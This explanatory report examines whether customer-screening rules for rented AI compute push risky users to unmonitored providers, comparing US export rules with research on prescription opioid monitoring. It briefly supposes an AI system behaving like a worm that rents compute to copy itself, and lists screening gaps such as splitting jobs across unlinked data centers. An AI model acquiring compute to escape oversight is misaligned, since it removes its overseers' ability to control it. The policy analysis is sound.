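# Do customer-screening rules for cloud compute push risky users to unmonitored providers?

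## The question, and the comparison with prescription monitoring

Customer screening for cloud compute means checking who rents the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Banks have long screened account holders this way, and call it "know your customer" (KYC). Governments have begun to apply it to companies that rent out AI chips, to make it harder for hostile militaries and hacking groups to open accounts. Some of the people a provider turns away will drop their plans. Others will move to a provider that does not check, perhaps abroad, and the authorities will lose sight of them. Moving to another channel because of screening is called displacement. There is very little direct evidence on how much displacement a compute rule would cause.

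Prescription opioid monitoring provides the closest thing to a long record of whether screening pushes people to unmonitored suppliers. US states built databases that let doctors see which patients were collecting too many pills. Many states later required doctors to check them, and researchers have since tried to estimate how many patients who were refused pills switched to heroin.

### Renting compute and screening the renter

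Compute is computing power, mostly from specialized AI chips. Few developers own enough of it to train a large model, so most rent it from a compute provider, a company that gives customers network access to machines in its data centers. Legal texts often call this service "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), three US companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud) held about two-thirds of a market worth roughly $180 billion.

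A cloud provider bills by the hour for each chip, so it can work out how many calculations a customer has bought. It normally cannot see what the calculations are for, because contracts protect the customer's code and data, and some services make looking technically impossible. Orders in the tens of millions of dollars usually pass through a sales team. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, built their proposal on these facts. They also pointed out that renting chips has an advantage over selling them, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment but nobody can recall one after export.

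Their version of screening resembles opening a company bank account. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and directors. It also collects identifying details for the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company in practice or owns at least 25 percent of it. It checks these details against government registries and US lists of restricted parties, asks in broad terms what the compute is for, and looks into anyone the customer sublets to. The provider keeps checking during service, so it would look again at a customer who described a small project and then started ordering enough compute for a large training run.

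Providers already hold much of this information, some of it for billing, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) documents. In June 2026, however, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers. A rule in force since November 19 does require a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" compute to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

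Customer screening should catch three kinds of risky user. The first is a state-backed developer, such as a laboratory with ties to China's People's Liberation Army, that rents the chips US export controls stop it from buying. The second is a criminal group that rents servers to launch attacks, or to run a model that writes malicious code and scans networks for weak points. Allison and Triolo trace the US screening effort to this concern, noting that President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had exploited Microsoft's cloud services in the SolarWinds breach. The third is an AI system that rents compute for itself. Egan and Heim note in a footnote that a model behaving like a computer worm might seek more compute to copy itself, and that a provider requiring a real legal entity behind every account would make this harder.

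These users need very different amounts of compute. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of connected chips, and few places can supply them. A hacking group may need a handful of servers. Egan and Heim proposed to start screening at about the amount of compute used to train models such as GPT-4, and accepted that this would miss smaller models that already raised worries about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

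### The warning of 2023

Microsoft suggested customer checks for AI compute before Egan and Heim, who added a detailed scheme with a threshold, a list of checks and an enforcement plan. Their scheme is the starting point here because they also saw how it might backfire. They wrote that if the United States acted alone, its providers would become less attractive, and customers who put a high value on privacy would go to places with looser rules.

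Egan and Heim's warning is a sentence or two long, gives no estimate of how many customers would leave, and is milder than the worry that has grown out of it. They had in mind customers who care about privacy, which could include drug companies guarding their data as well as spies, and they feared that the United States would lose its leadership in compute and AI. The departures would increase danger only if risky customers were among those who left and did more harm unmonitored than they would have done if monitored.

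Egan and Heim did not think the problem was fatal. They cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide large enough for a big training run, most of them owned by US technology companies, so even a purely American rule would have wide reach. In the longer term, they wanted Europe, Japan and other partners to adopt matching rules, with the US threatening to withhold chips if necessary. But their account of banking gives reason for caution. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led them to comply. Reports then rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. The account includes no count of the customers who left the banks, which would be the most relevant figure here.

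### How prescription monitoring works

A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) is a state database of dispensed controlled drugs, which are drugs that carry a risk of abuse. Pharmacists enter each sale, and doctors can look up a patient's history before writing another prescription. New York started a program in 1918 and dropped it three years later, and California started one in 1939, according to the PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities* (2024). Kentucky opened the first electronic database in 1999. Missouri, the last state to join, opened its own in December 2023, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs State-by-State Overview* (2025).

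The databases target diversion, the passing of legally supplied drugs to people not meant to have them. (The term also covers legally exported chips that end up with a forbidden buyer.) They are best at catching doctor shopping, in which a patient collects opioids from several doctors who do not know about one another. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"*, linked 146 million opioid prescriptions from 2008 to individual patients and found an extreme group, 0.7 percent of buyers, who averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers that year. This group bought only 1.9 percent of all opioid prescriptions.

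Prescription monitoring is limited because a database of pharmacy sales cannot track a pill after it is sold. The Congressional Research Service, in *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2018), reported that 53 percent of people who misused painkillers in 2016 got them from a friend or relative, as a gift, by purchase or by theft. Compute providers have a similar gap in what they can monitor when an approved customer sublets to someone else.

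For years, doctors hardly used the databases. In Florida, fewer than one physician in ten had created a login a year after the program began. States responded with use mandates, or "must-access" laws, which require prescribers to check the database before prescribing, in circumstances that vary by state. New York's 2013 mandate raised daily queries from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. Buchmueller and Carey (2017) report both figures in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, and argue that earlier studies found weak effects partly because they lumped unused databases together with used ones. Compute screening in mid-2026 resembled the early databases. CNAS judged that providers probably collected some customer information, but with no structured duty to verify or report it.

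Heroin was a substitute for the pills because it is an opioid with a similar effect on the body, and it was cheap. In an interview for *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, a man from Connecticut described going broke on street painkillers until a friend took him to buy heroin, which cost far less and felt at least as strong. A state official interviewed for *State laws and policies to reduce opioid-related harm* explained that clamping down shrinks the supply of pills and raises their price. The fear that restrictions would push people to heroin became more serious after 2013, as fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that dealers mixed into heroin, spread through the illegal market.

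This doesn't prove that monitoring caused the switch. As *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* points out, heroin became cheaper, purer and more plentiful in the same years that pills became scarce, and some people would have switched anyway.

The comparison with compute runs as follows.

| | Prescription monitoring | Compute screening |
|---|---|---|
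| Screener | Doctor or pharmacist with access to a state database | Compute provider |
| Screened person | Patient who asks for an opioid | Customer who asks for chips, and its owners |
| Screened good | Prescription opioids | Time on AI chips |
| Alternative source | Out-of-state doctor, a friend's pills, heroin, fentanyl | Foreign provider, provider that does not check, smuggled chips |
| Harm | Addiction and overdose, mostly to the user | Cyberattacks, weapons or military gains, mostly to others |

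### What a refused user can do

A refusal, by a doctor or by a compute provider, has four possible outcomes.

- The user gives up. This is the aim if the user was dangerous and a cost if not, as when a patient in real pain goes without.
- The user moves to another screened provider and faces another check. A doctor in the same state can see the patient's earlier prescriptions. Compute providers have no common database, and Egan and Heim thought US antitrust law might stand in the way of one. A customer could therefore split a large job among several providers, which is the compute version of doctor shopping.
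- The user moves to a foreign provider, as a patient might drive to a doctor in the next state. Foreign does not have to mean unscreened, since the other country may have rules of its own.
- The user moves to an unmonitored channel, where no one checks identity or reports to an authority. For opioids this is the street dealer.

Some patients who lost access to pills turned to out-of-state doctors, diverted pills or heroin, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022). The proportions matter more than the list, because a rule that leads most refused users to stop has a very different effect from one that sends most of them to a dealer.

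Customers can also leave before any provider refuses them, so a count of refusals would miss them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely. It thinks Chinese firms most likely prefer data centers there to those in the US because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

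### How researchers separate the rule from the trend

Heroin use was rising in many places at once, so a rise after a mandate is weak evidence that the mandate caused it. The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that did not.

Take two invented states, Alder and Birch. Alder passes a use mandate and Birch does not. Before the mandate, heroin kills 4 people per 100,000 each year in Alder and 5 in Birch. Two years later the rates are 9 and 8. Alder's rate went up by 5, but Birch's went up by 3 with no mandate at all, so the method credits the mandate with the remainder:

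$$(9-4)-(8-5)=2$$

That is 2 extra deaths per 100,000. Looking at Alder alone would have given an estimate of 5, and comparing the two states only at the end would have given 1.

The answer is right only under three assumptions, which *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists for this simplest design. One is parallel trends, meaning that Alder's rate would also have gone up by 3 without the mandate. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two states moved together in earlier years. Buchmueller and Carey ran this check for their mandate states and generally found no significant difference in trend before the laws took effect. Another assumption is no anticipation, meaning that nobody responds to the mandate before it takes effect. If Alder's doctors began refusing patients as soon as the legislature voted, some of the extra deaths would fall in the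 "before" year, and the estimate would be too small.

The last assumption is no spillover, meaning that Alder's mandate does not affect Birch. Displacement violates this. Suppose some of Alder's refused patients buy heroin in Birch and die there, accounting for 1 of the 3 points by which Birch's rate rose. Without the mandate, Birch's rate would have risen by only 2 points, so the mandate added 3 deaths per 100,000 in Alder and 1 in Birch. The calculation still gives 2, because it subtracts the harm in Birch from the harm in Alder.

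With pills, the error runs the other way. If Alder's pharmacies fill 10 fewer opioid prescriptions per 100 residents, and Birch's fill 2 more for visitors from Alder, the method reports a fall of 12. If the states are the same size, the combined fall is only 8 per 100 Alder residents. Travel across the border therefore makes the mandate look more effective at reducing pill prescriptions than it is, and hides part of the harm it does through heroin. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) gives the general result that the direction of the spillover determines whether an estimate is too low or too high.

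Studies of prescription monitoring face this problem. *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?* compares prescribers in Kentucky, which adopted a broad mandate in 2012, with prescribers in Indiana, the control. Neighboring states are useful to compare because the same economy and drug markets tend to affect both, but patients can also easily drive from one to the other. Buchmueller and Carey addressed this by separately measuring how often patients obtained opioids from out-of-state prescribers. The problem is worse for compute, because the natural comparison group for a national screening rule is providers in other countries, where a refused customer would look next.

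## Establish who the compute rules screen and who they miss

The United States has no law that makes cloud providers check every customer. It controls exports of AI chips, and during 2026 the Commerce Department began attaching customer checks to those controls. These checks mainly concern whether a customer belongs to a company based in an arms-embargoed country, above all China. A ransomware gang based elsewhere faces only the checks its provider chooses to make.

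Four US measures matter most. Their thresholds use total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| Measure | Who must check | Whom | Threshold | What follows a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed cloud rule, January 2024 (never in force) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers and their owners | None for identity checks | A report to Commerce in some cases, and possibly a cutoff |
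| Chip-export rule, January 2026 | The Chinese buyer, with the exporter vouching for it | Remote users of the exported chips | Covers chips under 21,000 TPP each | No access |
| § 744.24, November 2026 | Chip exporters and foreign data centers | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total | A license application |
| Five-country rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters | Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except US-headquartered ones | Any covered chip | A license application |

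### The rule for US providers that never took effect

The January 2021 executive order on cloud identity checks told the Commerce Department to write the rules, which it proposed in January 2024. The draft would have required every US provider, and every foreign reseller of its services, to run a written identification program for foreign customers. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The identity check had no minimum rental size, so it would have applied to a foreigner renting a single small server.

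The draft would also have required providers to report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and it would have let Commerce order providers to restrict accounts from particular people or countries. The AI reporting requirement came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

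Commerce had not issued a final version when CNAS wrote in June 2026, and the proposal is best treated as dormant. Trump's revocation left the 2021 order behind the identity checks in place, so Commerce could still finish that part without Congress. Of the four measures, only this proposal would have made providers identify a foreign hacker renting a few machines in the US.

### Screening as a condition of buying chips

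The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, used to presume it would refuse licenses to send advanced chips to China. In a rule published on January 15, 2026, it moved to case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP) and under a memory bandwidth limit (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

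An applicant has to satisfy several conditions, including a cap on the seller's shipments of the product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to US customers for use in the United States. The rule's text in the Federal Register also requires the buyer to follow "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Those parties include organizations that BIS restricts under part 744 of its regulations, which also contains its main blacklist, the Entity List.

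BIS also wants to know who the remote users are. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* advises exporters to list remote users from the jurisdictions that the rule names. Mayer Brown (2026) describes two further commitments for buyers that will sell "AI as a service", which lets customers use a model without renting the chips directly. These buyers may not transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without disclosing it, or give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

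This leaves a Chinese data center screening users for the US government, while an exporter vouches for screening it does not run. Whether the condition works depends on how often BIS checks. Mayer Brown expects more checks and notes that BIS's 2026 budget increase includes at least $10 million for enforcement.

Chinese-owned companies outside China were a separate problem. In May, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licenses for chip sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips were going. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that bona fide data center operators could continue using chips they already had "until further notice from BIS". Six months later, BIS wrote a new rule for data centers.

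### The November rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US export controls covered advanced chips but mostly did not cover remote access to them. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia, and some reportedly did.

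The interim final rule that took effect on November 19 narrows this gap but leaves the old opinions partly in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now controls the supply of chips to the data center but does not license the rental itself. Under the new § 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center supplying a significant volume of compute to a covered company. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) describes this as a logical extension of the bureau's limits on selling chips to the same companies.

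In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller who never asks a Malaysian data center about its tenants is therefore taking a risk. The rule also explicitly requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) to do due diligence, which must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

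The license requirement itself uses a narrower test based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai owns a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns a Singapore startup that rents 1,000 H100 chips in Malaysia. The startup is covered because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. If the founders moved the parent to Singapore, the headquarters test would no longer cover the startup, even with the same people in charge. Egan and Heim's check on beneficial owners would also have required identifying the people who ultimately own the company.

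The rule applies even to people who never bought a chip from an American. If a data center imports its chips when it has no Chinese customers and signs one a year later, that change of use also requires a license. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies whether or not the person holding the chips took part in the original sale. The rule also covers controlled US chips inside foreign-made servers, and sellers cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of US content.

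BIS reviews license applications case by case, so it may approve some Chinese tenants even after a match. The provider may wait months for a decision, and the customer has a reason to look elsewhere in the meantime.

#### Recommender systems and existing customers

Compute for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos an online shop or social network shows each user, needs no license. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the customer uses the compute exclusively for this purpose, and it carries reporting duties, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

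This exception will be hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. Unless a data center operator inspects the work, it has to rely on the customer's word and on indirect signs such as patterns of power use.

Data centers that were already supplying covered customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Losing access to Nvidia chips would be a serious penalty for a provider that plans to keep buying them, but a weak one for a provider that has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also describes BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese tenants as contestable, so some operators may fight them. The public can comment on the rule until January 19.

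#### Five countries, and a warning to the rest

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. This requirement applies no matter who rents the chips, so a supplier needs a license even to ship to a Malaysian provider with no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

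Chips bound for companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026) describes these reports as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, and Morrison Foerster says that the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must file them. The exemption gives US cloud companies in Southeast Asia an advantage over local ones, but § 744.24 still applies, so an American provider in Johor needs to count the compute it rents to Chinese companies.

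BIS also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system, and it may blacklist the foreign companies involved. US states with prescription monitoring mandates could not threaten their neighbors this way when patients drove over the border. The threat is untested so far, and carrying it out against a country that hosts American data centers would also hurt the US.

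China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, without naming any. The package also makes two smaller changes. It tightens the checks on foundries and chip packagers, so that designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to get advanced chips made abroad. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and the weights of some advanced models.

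### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold in H100s is then

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832}\approx 758$$

A customer with 757 H100s stays just below the threshold. The same number applies to the H200, which has more and faster memory but the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP, reaches the threshold at about 334 chips. At eight chips per server, 757 H100s fill about 95 servers and draw around a megawatt, a small part of a modern AI data center.

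To estimate what a customer could train, divide the threshold by 16 to get its speed in 16-bit operations, which is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, per second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they reach 40 percent of peak speed:

$$7.5\times10^{17}\times 7.8\times10^{6}\times 0.4\approx 2.3\times10^{24}$$

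That is about seven times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and about a ninth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The total would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations at 30 percent of peak speed and 2.9 × 10²⁴ at 50 percent.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a more useful comparison because it published its own numbers. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. In 90 days, 757 chips supply 1.64 million chip-hours, or 59 percent of that total, and they would finish the run in about five months. These figures leave out earlier experiments, which can take more compute than the final run.

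So a customer below the threshold could not train a 2026 frontier model in 90 days with DeepSeek's 2024 methods, but it could train a capable model or adapt an existing one. Better training methods also increase what the same chips can do. The threshold is set in TPP, which measures how fast chips can work, so a customer may keep 757 H100s for as long as it likes. After a year, it would have used about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold based on the total compute a customer used, which would eventually cover a slow training run.

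The rental bill might not attract attention either. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 757 H100s for 90 days would cost about $3.3 million, which in most cases is too little to involve a cloud company's sales team.

Running a finished model takes far less compute. A single server with eight H100s has about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1 percent of the threshold, and can run many of the models that developers publish for anyone to download. The threshold therefore doesn't stop hacking groups, even those that work for the Chinese state, from running these models.

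The rules add up compute across "linked" data centers, meaning those the operator has networked to share resources and balance work as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites check whether BIS could count them together. A customer can stay under the threshold at each data center by renting from several that aren't linked. Banks call this tactic structuring when customers do it with cash deposits.

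Descriptions of the rule also differ on whether separate customers' compute is added together. BIS's summary refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies". Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would be subject to the license requirement only on the second reading, which counts their 800 H100s together as 12.7 million TPP. The law firm calls the threshold and the method of adding up compute key issues, and recommends that industry consider commenting on them.

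### Sellers that screen more strictly than the rule

Chip sellers have since begun to refuse customers that the rule would allow. Before the rule, in early November, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule, sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly told neoclouds, the smaller providers that specialize in renting AI chips, that they would not supply any company that rented capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing CNBC).

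Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, collect further reports of the same kind. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. These reports are all second-hand, and some of the actions they describe may reflect the new license requirement for Southeast Asia more than worry about tenants.

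Sellers are cautious because of the knowledge standard. A seller that misjudges a data center's tenants risks a violation, while one that refuses the order loses a single sale and has other buyers waiting. In practice, the threshold for Chinese customers may now be zero, with sellers refusing even an order for 100 chips. Estimates of displacement should therefore count the customers that sellers and providers refuse in practice, who probably outnumber those the rule covers.

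### Congress and other governments

BIS's rule leaves the rental itself outside export law. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to remote access, which would let BIS require a license for the service as well as the chip. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* on November 12 that the bill had passed the House and that it, or something similar, would probably move forward. Nanos and colleagues still listed it among coming legislation on December 4, two weeks after the BIS rule took effect.

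The bill matters most for data centers in the United States, because BIS controls exports and chips that stay in the country are not exported. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Malaysia could in principle move to American data centers, where the provider has no binding duty to verify it. Fear of American surveillance is one reason it might not.

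Outside the United States, no government appears to have an equivalent rule for renting compute. The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the companies that develop models, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It does not require data centers to ask who is training models on their hardware. The United Kingdom has no comparable screening duty. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or move through the country high-performance AI chips of US origin. The permit rule addresses smuggling but does not cover foreign customers who remotely use chips that stay in Malaysia. For now, US law reaches foreign data centers mainly by controlling the chips they need.

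### Who is not covered

The following users and providers remain outside the binding US rules in December 2026.

- Customers below the threshold. A Chinese company may rent up to 757 H100s at one data center without triggering § 744.24, if it can find a provider whose suppliers allow it.
- Customers with no tie to the listed countries. A criminal group in a country outside D:5 can rent any number of chips as far as § 744.24 is concerned, unless it appears on another US blacklist. So can a company that acts for a Chinese laboratory, if its owners hide the connection well enough that neither the seller nor the provider has "knowledge" of it.
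- Customers of data centers inside the United States, including Chinese companies, unless another restriction applies to them by name.
- Customers with an approved exemption for recommender systems, who could misuse the chips for other work.
- Providers without controlled US technology. This group is smaller than it sounds, because the controls also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, and they cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. It consists mainly of providers with Chinese-designed chips such as Huawei's Ascend. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could itself breach US rules, but it has little power over a data center in China that buys nothing from American suppliers.
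- AI systems that rent compute for themselves. None of the rules in force requires a provider to confirm that a person or a real company stands behind an account, so a model with a working payment card would meet only the provider's own checks.

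## Learn where patients went when prescriptions were monitored

The US rule on remote access to chips is only weeks old, so nobody has had time to measure where refused customers went. Economists have studied prescription monitoring by comparing states that opened databases, or required prescribers to check them, at different times. Their data came from insurance claims, drug surveys, police reports and death certificates. Monitoring reduced doctor shopping and opioid prescribing. Several studies also found that heroin use or heroin deaths rose afterwards, although the headline figures make the size of the rise look much more certain than it is.

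### What use mandates achieved

Buchmueller and Carey studied claims from 2007 to 2013 in Medicare Part D, the US public drug insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. In those years, 17 states opened their first prescription-monitoring database without requiring anyone to use it, and ten states mandated the use of theirs. The databases without a mandate had no measurable effect on misuse. After a mandate, the share of patients with opioid prescriptions from five or more prescribers fell by 8 percent relative to other states, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 percent.

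Doctor shopping also shows up in billing records, because doctors bill Medicare under a separate code for new patients. The share of people with four or more new-patient visits in six months fell by 15 percent. Buchmueller and Carey estimated that mandates in every state would save Medicare $174 million every six months on these visits alone.

The mandates varied widely. Five states required a check for nearly every opioid patient, while three required one only when the doctor was suspicious. Louisiana's law applied only to pain clinics and Oklahoma's only to methadone. The broad laws had the largest effect on excessive quantities, such as more than seven months' supply in six months, though even the weak ones reduced doctor shopping. To test the result, the researchers looked at statins and antidepressants, which few people shop around for, and found no change.

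These claims record the pills that Medicare paid for, so they don't distinguish a patient who gave up opioids from one who began buying heroin. The study can show that fewer people shopped for doctors, and it found that some used prescribers in other states, but it mostly cannot show what people did instead. Hospital and doctors' claims for opioid poisoning fell slightly after mandates, but the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

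### Which patients lost their prescriptions

No single dataset follows a person from the pharmacy to the illegal market, so Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021) combined several in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*: private insurance claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield, a national household survey on drug use, street prices, hospital records and death certificates. They compared states before and after each opened an electronic database, whether or not it had a mandate.

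Opening a prescription-monitoring database cut the number of opioid prescriptions by about 14 percent and the number of people receiving them by nearly as much. The average dose and length of a prescription did not change. Doctors refused some patients altogether and prescribed to the rest as before.

Prescriptions to people who had received no opioids in the previous six months fell by 22.5 percent. A state would want that result, since some of those people would have become addicted. The number of long-term users, with at least 90 days' supply in a year, also fell, by 12.4 percent. These users were about 1 percent of the insured but took 85 percent of all the opioids, measured by strength. Many were probably dependent, and stopping suddenly causes withdrawal.

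The 14 percent fall conflicts with Buchmueller and Carey's finding that a database alone has no effect. Balestra and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that their patients were younger and privately insured. Timing may also matter, because their insurance claims begin in 2012, and Mallatt's *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Prescriptions and Heroin* (2018) lists 30 states that had given prescribers online access before then. Those states have no earlier claims for comparison, so the 14 percent must come mainly from states that opened their databases later. Federal records of oxycodone and hydrocodone shipments, which start in 2006 and cover all patients, show a smaller fall of 6.3 percent.

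### How many turned to heroin

In the household survey, the number of people who had ever used heroin rose by 8.5 percent after a state opened its database (Balestra and colleagues round this to 9). The number who had ever taken painkillers without a prescription rose by 3 percent. The street price of oxycodone rose about 15 percent and that of morphine about 18 percent, which is consistent with pills having become scarce. The prices of Viagra and Ritalin, which doctors had no new reason to refuse, did not change. The survey showed no increase in the number of people receiving treatment for drug use.

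The heroin figure is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 20 percent, so it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

#### How the one-in-six estimate works

Balestra and colleagues' best-known result is that for every six people who lost legal access to opioids, about one started using heroin. They reached it by dividing the rise in heroin use by the fall in prescription recipients, and then adjusting for the fact that far fewer people use heroin than receive prescriptions:

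$$\frac{8.5\%}{13.5\%}\times\frac{\text{people who have used heroin}}{\text{people who receive opioid prescriptions}}\approx 0.63\times 0.29\approx 0.18$$

The 0.29 is worked backwards here from their answer of 0.18, which is a little more than one in six.

Their data covered heroin use in the whole population but prescriptions only for the privately insured, so they made different assumptions about everyone else. The table gives their results. The middle column is a reconstruction that assumes 69 percent of people had private coverage, the share that reproduces all four of their figures.

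| Assumption about people without private insurance | Fall in prescription recipients overall | New heroin users per person who lost access |
|---|---|---|
| All of them stopped receiving opioids | 40% | 0.06 (one in 17) |
| They lost access at the same rate as the privately insured | 13.5% | 0.18 (one in six) |
| They lost access at the 2.4% rate Buchmueller and Carey found in Medicare | 10% | 0.24 (one in four) |
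| None of them lost access | 9% | 0.26 (one in four) |

This range covers only the uncertainty about insurance. Putting the confidence interval for heroin use into the same formula gives a range from about zero to 0.4, even if everyone lost access at the same rate.

#### What the estimate leaves out

The denominator counts only people with their own prescriptions. Someone who took a relative's pills and switched to heroin when the relative's doctor stopped prescribing counts as a new heroin user but not as a person who lost access. Balestra and colleagues therefore call their figures a conservative upper bound on the true rate of switching.

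For dependent patients, the one-in-six estimate may instead be too low. The people who "lost access" include those who never received a first prescription, few of whom would have sought heroin. If most of the people who switched were long-term users, more than one in six long-term users switched.

The estimate also relies on a survey question about whether a person has ever used heroin, so it counts someone who tried it once the same as a daily user and misses relapses by former users. The data don't link individual refused patients to new heroin users. Balestra and colleagues infer that link from other research, including a finding that nearly 80 percent of heroin users had taken prescription opioids first.

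The ratio of 0.29 also looks high. Mallatt's tabulation of the same household survey for 1990 to 2014 shows that 2.2 percent of people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and 1.1 percent of everyone else had ever used heroin. A ratio of 0.29 would mean that only about 4 to 8 percent of people were receiving opioid prescriptions. Yet around a quarter of Medicare drug-plan members took opioids in 2010. Medicare patients are older and sicker than average, but if only 15 percent of the whole population received a prescription and 1.5 percent had used heroin, the ratio would be 0.10 and the switching rate about one in 16. The one-in-six figure is better treated as a rough guess than as a measured rate, and any forecast for compute that uses it has the same problems.

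### Deaths from pills and deaths from heroin

Since 1999, US death certificates have distinguished between types of opioid. Balestra and colleagues found that after a state opened its database, deaths involving the common prescription opioids fell by 7.3 percent, while deaths involving heroin or synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose by 14 percent. Total opioid deaths stayed about the same. Hospitals also admitted fewer people for pill poisonings and more for heroin poisonings, and the cost of treating opioid poisonings rose by 3 percent.

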